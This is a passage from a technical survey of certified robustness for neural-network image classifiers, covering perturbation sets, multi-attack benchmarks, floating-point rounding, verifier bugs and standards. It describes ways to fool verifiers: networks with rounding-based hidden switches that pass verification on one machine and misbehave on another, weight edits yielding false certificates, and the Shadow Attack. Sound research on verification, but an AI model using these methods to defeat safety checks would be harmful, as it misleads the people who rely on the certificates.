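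Later results cast doubt on the estimated limit, though not on the theorem. Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 network reached 66.04% at the same radius, just below the limit. Because some of the verifier's runs timed out, the network's true figure could be as high as 72.62%. At 8/255, where the limit should be lower than 67.49%, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure is only an upper bound, so it doesn't refute the limit, but for the limit to hold, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples on more than 6% of the test images. More likely, the estimated limit is too low. Zhang and Sun calculated it by estimating, from a finite collection of images, how densely each class fills a space of 3,072 dimensions, and such estimates are very rough.

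Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in standard datasets don't overlap. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. A classifier can label every image correctly and be robust at radius ε only if each of these distances is at least 2ε.

| Images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance between training images | Usual ε |
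|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The distances were large enough in all four datasets, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. The paper also proves that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right and robust at radius r. This classifier assigns each input to the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

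Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, not only the images in a training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, so some overlap between classes is inevitable. They cite a re-annotation in which over a third of CIFAR-10 images were not given a single fixed label.

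Separation between classes within a dataset can't justify a radius. In MNIST, digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so a perfectly accurate classifier could be robust at 0.3. Yet people gave new labels to about a quarter of the digits altered by hand within 0.3. The altered digits are not in the dataset, so they don't affect the measured distances.

Separation does show that certified accuracy on the standard test sets could be much higher. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise well. Overlap may still limit accuracy on new images, but nobody has established by how much. An evaluator also can't make a score independent of the threat by dividing it by the highest achievable score, because that maximum depends on the perturbation set too.

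### The dispute over formalising similarity

All of these difficulties would disappear if someone could define a set containing exactly the images that people would label the same way. A distance could do this if it placed every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Given the distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify every image correctly by choosing the nearest example.

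Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can specify general similarity formally enough for a proof. A second network could measure whether two images look alike, but an attacker might then fool it and the classifier together, and a certificate that relied on it would be worthless. Making the second network provably stable, as LipSim does, would remove this weakness but wouldn't make its measurements match people's judgements.

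Afzal and colleagues approximated human judgement with a group of nine MNIST classifiers, accepting any label that at least three of them chose. The group accepted only 35 of the 79 counterexamples that a manual check found acceptable, and it also accepted 13 that the manual check rejected. Learned perturbation sets have the same weakness, since proofs that use them cover only what the generator can produce.

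A certificate needs only a set that contains no image with a different label, even if the set leaves out many images with the same label, so it doesn't require a perfect measure of similarity. A small lp ball comes close to meeting this condition, and Mangal and colleagues therefore defend lp robustness as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a network that fails inside a small ball also fails against the stronger attacker. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can only put stickers on a sign, because that attacker can't produce most of the images in the ball. Meeting the minimum requirement also doesn't show that a network withstands anything outside the ball.

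Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the small ball doesn't describe any real attacker. They looked for products and services that someone would want to attack, and sorted the threats by what the attacker is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
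| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input that has certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In many of these cases, a less noticeable change would help the attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case where the attack required one. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed a randomly drawn input and a limit on the norm of the change. Some cited altered stop signs as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. They conclude that researchers who claim a security benefit should start from a realistic attacker.

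Their examples also show a limit of local robustness. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original input for a perturbation set to surround. A certified radius around existing messages gives little information about whether the filter will catch a new one.

The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Failing inside a small ball is evidence of a defect, whatever the application. A network's security in a particular application depends on what its attackers can do, which no general metric can determine. Training even for small radii made MNIST networks less responsive to real changes in a digit. This finding counts against the minimum requirement, but it comes from one simple dataset.

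### Scores over many attacks

Some researchers avoid formal definitions and measure accuracy under many attacks that the developer was not supposed to train against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which used six attacks, including adversarially placed fog and snowflakes, at six strengths each. To make the attacks comparable, the researchers divided a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that networks trained against that attack had achieved.

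The benchmark showed that increasing robustness in one norm can reduce robustness to other attacks. When Kang and colleagues made the l-infinity changes used in training eight times larger, the score against l-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Networks trained against l2 changes averaged up to 50.7 on those six attacks.

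A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, changed the attacks, their strengths and how the score is calculated. The score is now the plain average of a network's accuracy under eight attacks, each at a single medium strength. The next table compares DINOv2, a large vision transformer without adversarial training, with a smaller transformer trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255.

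| Attack | DINOv2 | l-infinity-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG (changes in the compressed image) | 14.3% | 52.6% |
| Elastic (warping) | 42.6% | 26.3% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 39.7% | 47.2% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 17.7% | 13.8% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 46.2% | 8.1% |
| Pixel (uneven pixelation) | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Snow | 14.2% | 27.1% |
| Gabor (overlaid noise patterns) | 29.9% | 19.5% |
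| Average of all eight | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Average without Kaleidoscope | 25.1% | 28.3% |

DINOv2 has the higher average, but removing one attack reverses the order. Kaufmann and colleagues selected the eight attacks from a collection of nineteen for their diversity and effectiveness. An equally reasonable selection could produce a different ranking. They define their score as the expected accuracy under a distribution of attackers, which makes explicit the assumption that each of the eight attacks is equally likely and no other attack occurs.

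Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. For every attack, they divided the network's accuracy by that of a small reference network trained against that attack, and scaled the ratio so that 100 means equal accuracy. They summarised each network's 180 ratios by the average and by the lowest, or worst-case, ratio. The highest average was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average. The ranking therefore depends on how the evaluator combines the results, even when the list of attacks is fixed.

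Neither summary is threat-independent. An average depends on the list of attacks, their strengths, the weights and any reference networks. A worst-case score needs no weights, but it depends on the list, and adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. These scores are not attack-independent either, because a better search for snowflakes or polygons could lower them. They do, however, cover changes that no verifier can yet handle on networks of this size, and they can expose a weakness that an l-infinity certificate would never reveal.

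### What evaluators can report instead

An evaluator who must choose a threat can at least report results for several. A curve of certified accuracy against radius doesn't depend on a single ε. If one network's curve is higher everywhere, the ranking holds for every radius in that norm. But the curves often cross. Among the l2 results given earlier for CIFAR-10, BRONet leads AOL by 6.6 points at 36/255 and trails it by 6.5 points at 108/255, so a table with only one of these radii would not show that the ranking reverses.

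Different kinds of change need separate scores. If one network scores at least as well as another on every listed set of changes, no weighting of the scores can reverse their order. If the scores rank the networks differently, separate scores are more informative than an average, because the user may know which changes matter in a particular application. Dai and colleagues describe a version of this in which the user sets a threshold for each attack and accepts a network only if it meets them all.

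Each score also needs a full description of its set. For an image classifier, this includes the norm, the radius, the scale of the pixel values and whether altered images must stay within the valid range. For a rotation, it includes how the program fills the corners. Dreossi and colleagues' definition can serve as a checklist because it has a place for each of these choices.

A robustness claim at a large radius should come with evidence that changes of that size leave true labels intact. Researchers can test this as Tramèr and colleagues did, by altering test images as much as the set allows, trying to change what they show, and asking people to label the results. If people give many of the altered images new labels, the radius is too large for high certified accuracy to be a good sign.

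## From a proof to a deployed system

A certificate can fail in practice even if its perturbation set is well chosen and fully described. The theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Verifiers can also have bugs. Once a system is in use, nobody knows the true label of a new input, so a certificate may accompany a wrong answer.

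### When rounding breaks a proof

Most networks run in float32, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. In float32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gives 16,777,216 again, so subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0 instead of 1. In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same calculation gives 1.

The order of operations can also change the result. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2025) give an example in float64. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice gives 2⁵³, because each sum rounds back to 2⁵³. Adding the two 1s first and then 2⁵³ gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that uses the second order gets an interval that contains only 2⁵³ + 2, even if it rounds its bounds outward. A program that uses the first order gets 2⁵³, which is outside the proven interval. Ordinary processors and graphics cards can add the same numbers in different orders.

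Someone who builds a network can use this as a hidden switch. A neuron that subtracts 2⁵³ from the sum outputs 0 on one machine and 2 on the other, and later layers can respond differently to the two values. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Attila Szász and colleagues, concerns such networks, which can pass verification on one machine and misbehave on another.

Two earlier papers attacked verifiers through the input or the weights:

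- Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took an already trained network and a complete verifier, and searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. At such inputs, a tiny rounding error decides whether an adversarial example lies inside the ball. They found inputs that the verifier wrongly declared robust. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.
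- Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. A trigger in the input activates the hidden behaviour.

A complete verifier finds the exact distance to the decision boundary, which leaves no room for rounding error. A Lipschitz bound usually underestimates that distance, so Lipschitz certificates might seem safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this slack is enough to absorb rounding errors. The certifier he tested computes in exact fractions, and its code has a computer-checked proof of correctness.

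His first search found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried, but only at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A second search, limited to images whose pixels have one of the usual 256 levels, found none at the standard radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

Murray then altered the weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancel the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing and leaves the Lipschitz constant the same. But float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to a neuron's value of 0.02 gives exactly 1,000,000, and the later subtraction can't recover the 0.02.

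The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The true numbers could be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a network that its operator trained, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

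### An allowance for rounding

A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's remedy keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds two allowances. If m is the margin that the computer reports at x, the certificate requires

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

1. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₁, where E₁ limits the rounding error at x.
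2. Moving to any x′ within ε lowers the exact margin by at most Lε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is lower than the exact one by at most E₂, which limits the rounding error throughout the ball.

In the two-pixel example, with m = 0.3, L = 4 and ε = 0.05, the first two terms leave 0.1, so the certificate holds if the allowances total less than 0.1. The program computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds new error, which grows with the size of the numbers. The program also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

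The next table shows the share of test inputs that received a certificate, whether or not the model's answer was right. HIGGS is a set of simulated particle collisions, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. The last column gives results for a version that also runs each input in float64 to measure the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Data | l2 radius | No allowance | With allowance | With measurement |
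|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the ratio of the input's l2 length to the radius, which is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Large inputs produce large rounding errors and a small radius keeps Lε small, so on CIFAR-10 the allowances are on average slightly bigger than Lε. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only about one point.

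The certifier rejected every counterexample from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. Checking each input takes at most about 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In float64 the allowance doesn't reduce the number of certified inputs, but in float16, a shorter format, the method certifies none.

Bound-propagation verifiers can also account for rounding, but they lose more certified accuracy. Murray tested ERAN, an older verifier of this type, on an l-infinity box inside each l2 ball. Accounting for only part of the float32 rounding reduced ERAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.3% to 3.0%. The certified accuracy of Murray's method, with measurement, fell from 36.0% to 27.5%.

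Researchers disagree about whether any earlier verifier is sound for real computers. Murray counts ERAN and a few others as sound, but according to slides from Continental, no existing verifier is. The disagreement seems to be about how much of the computer's behavior the proof has to cover. A verifier can handle rounding correctly for one order of addition and still be wrong about a machine that uses another. Murray's error bounds hold for any order, but not for hardware that combines several operations into one. Continental (2026) reports two new verifiers designed to handle changes in the order of addition.

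### Bugs in verifiers

A correct theorem does not protect against mistakes in the code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs in the published program for GloRo networks, one of which affects networks with small weights. To trigger this bug, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The program eventually computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

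The other bug made the program certify, at every radius, any input on which all classes get the same score. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent.

They also identified a flaw in the method. The program uses power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, the computed Lipschitz constant is too low and the certified radius is too large.

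Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks that the code meets a stated specification, in this case the definition of local robustness. Their certifier replaces power iteration with a method that approaches the same value from above, and it uses exact fractions throughout. The calculation takes tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Murray later reduced the time for that whole network to about 20 seconds by using float64 and tracking the rounding error.

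Murray refuted certificates from this same certifier. Those refutations do not invalidate the Dafny proof, because the proof's specification describes a network that computes with real numbers.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

Verifiers with tens of thousands of lines of code are harder to prove correct, so researchers mostly test them. But nobody knows the right answer for a hard instance. If a verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, the proof may be valid or the attacks may have missed a counterexample.

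*SoundnessBench* (2024) gets around this by planting counterexamples. It trains networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to be correct and robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss those points. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT). The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version for the annual competition. Every instance in that version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains. The SAT ReLU benchmark described earlier also has known answers, with 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones.

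Even checking a counterexample requires care with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the property covers inputs up to 0.6, and the network changes its answer at 0.60001. One tool could correctly prove the property while another returned 0.60001 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have to accept both results.

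Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result can't be used against other tools. The organisers acknowledge that a borderline case might come out differently on another system, because this program also rounds.

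Eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955; NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The other five had 14 or fewer each; α,β-CROWN had one. These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not properly supply, so they don't show how many false proofs each tool produced.

Counts of incorrect results also leave out false proofs that nobody refuted. ACT had only ten incorrect results in the whole track, although no other tool came close to reproducing its vision transformer proofs. The unrefuted proofs may be valid, or their counterexamples may be too hard to find.

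### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead output its reasoning as a proof that a smaller program can check. Omri Isac and colleagues described such a verifier in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require such proofs.

The earlier proof for the one-input network, which split on the second ReLU, shows what such an output might contain. The verifier assumes f(x) ≤ 0 and derives a contradiction in each case. If the second ReLU is inactive, combining the assumption with ReLU(x) ≥ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0. If it is active, the assumption becomes 0.6 ≤ 0.

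Whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction. The proof lists the splits and the weights for each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and redoes the sums, in exact fractions if necessary. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the weights. But the proof can be long. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for one aircraft property, and a proof would have to include a contradiction for every remaining case.

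Each of these approaches leaves something unchecked:

| Approach | What it can catch or rule out | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Planted counterexamples | False proofs on the test networks | The verifier's results on all other networks |
| Competition rule of 2026 | False proofs that another tool refutes | Proofs that nobody has refuted, and the reference program |
| Checkable proofs | Errors in the reasoning for one instance | The checker, the translation of the network into constraints, and exact arithmetic in the network |
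| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | Errors in the certifier's code | Dafny and its compiler, and exact arithmetic in the network |
| Murray's certifier | False certificates caused by standard rounding | About 2,000 lines of unverified Python, and hardware that rounds in the standard way |

Murray wrote his proofs in Rocq, another language for computer-checked proofs, with the help of AI tools. The computer checks each step, whoever wrote it. But it can't check whether the definitions and theorem statements match what the author meant, so Murray checked those himself.

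### What a certificate tells a user

The user of a deployed system sees an answer and perhaps a certified radius, but not the true label. Cullen and colleagues stress that the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, which is not necessarily an adversarial example. If the current answer is wrong, the different answer may be the right one.

Murray's figures show how often certified answers are wrong when nobody is attacking. The last column below is certified accuracy divided by the share of inputs certified, before any allowance for rounding.

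| Data | Correct among all answers | Correct among certified answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 77.9% |
| HIGGS | 71.9% | 75.6% |

On ordinary inputs, a certificate is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, but the strength of that evidence varies. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the certified answers were wrong.

An attacker can alter an image so that the network misclassifies it but still certifies it at a large radius. The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) by Amin Ghiasi and colleagues, searches for such an image using changes that are large in the lp norm but hard for people to notice. Ghiasi and colleagues call the resulting certificates "spoofed", but they acknowledge that the attack doesn't invalidate the certificates themselves, because the altered image lies outside the certified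 ball around the original.

This can happen with the two-pixel classifier. The image (0.5, 0.4) has a margin of 0.3 for "cat" and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. An attacker who changes it to (0.2, 0.5) gets the answer "dog" with a margin of 0.4 and a radius of 0.133. Both certificates are valid, although the wrong answer has the larger radius.

If the original image has a certified radius r and the altered image gets a different answer with a certified radius s, the attacker must have changed the image by more than r + s. Otherwise the two certified balls would overlap, and a point in both would need two answers. Here the change was 0.3 in l-infinity, and r + s is 0.233.

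### Do certificates improve security?

The guarantee Mangal and colleagues proved for deployed systems, described earlier, implies that an input certified at radius ε is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues state in a theorem that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. These seemingly contradictory claims can both be true because they differ in two respects.

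First, Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the input by at most ε, and the Shadow Attack breaks this assumption. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays the same within such a limit. Second, Mangal and colleagues mean only that no alteration changed the answer, so an attacker may still have altered the input without success.

The two papers do conflict over what a missing certificate means. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information current methods provide is the absence of a certificate. Mangal and colleagues write that a failed check comes with no guarantee. The evidence favours Mangal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the certifier rejected 53.9% of the test images even without an allowance for rounding, but Murray's attacks found adversarial examples for only 33.4%. Some of the remaining 20.5% may be robust but have a Lipschitz bound too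 loose to prove it. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that anything is wrong, though an operator might reasonably send uncertified inputs to a person for review.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that users could compare certified radii to identify inputs that look risky, since adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries. Jung and Szyller found a pattern consistent with this when they trained a smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 after giving some training images false labels. The average certified radius was 0.061 on the mislabelled images and 0.449 on ordinary ones. However, they had deliberately mislabelled images that were likely to lie near a boundary. The Shadow Attack also searches for wrong answers with large radii. Cullen and colleagues call the comparison a heuristic without theoretical support.

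Their paper also argues that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows where no adversarial example exists and so narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would help if the network were secret, but an attacker who has the weights, as robustness research usually assumes, can compute the certificates anyway.

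They also have a broader concern that words like "guarantee" lead operators to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how organisations behave, which they do not measure. They point to differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, where researchers have raised a similar worry and begun to study how users understand its guarantees. Reporting the norm, the radius and the assumed limit on the attacker with every certificate would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, though few users could judge whether an l2 radius of 0.5 is enough.

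### Standards and regulators

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition is threat-independent, but the assessment procedure is not. The procedure begins with a statement of well-defined robustness goals and the metrics for judging them. ISO/IEC consider it too vague, for example, to require that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data, because the network could pass or fail depending on the input.

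The report describes formal methods as proofs of a property over a domain. When conditions change, the evaluator has to check whether the proof's domain still includes them. Formal evidence therefore needs a stated set of inputs, which for local robustness is the perturbation set. The report provides background and does not require anyone to prove robustness or to use a particular norm or radius. It notes that statistical tests, proofs and field trials each measure only part of robustness. A second part of the series, from 2023, covers formal methods in more detail.

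General security standards are less specific. Cullen and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, treat security as continuous monitoring. They suggest that recording certificates might be enough for a small organisation to satisfy an auditor.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for machine learning in 2023. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the domain of conditions in which a system will operate and to verify that the trained model is stable across it. The domain they define need not be an lp ball.

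For a network like those in ACAS Xu, the domain can be a range for each of five measurements, which a verifier accepts directly. The domain of a camera system is harder to specify, because no verifier accepts "a runway in daylight" as a description of pixel values. The applicant has to choose sets a verifier can handle, such as the camera shifts of 10 centimetres that Durand and colleagues tested, and argue separately that these sets represent the conditions the aircraft will meet.
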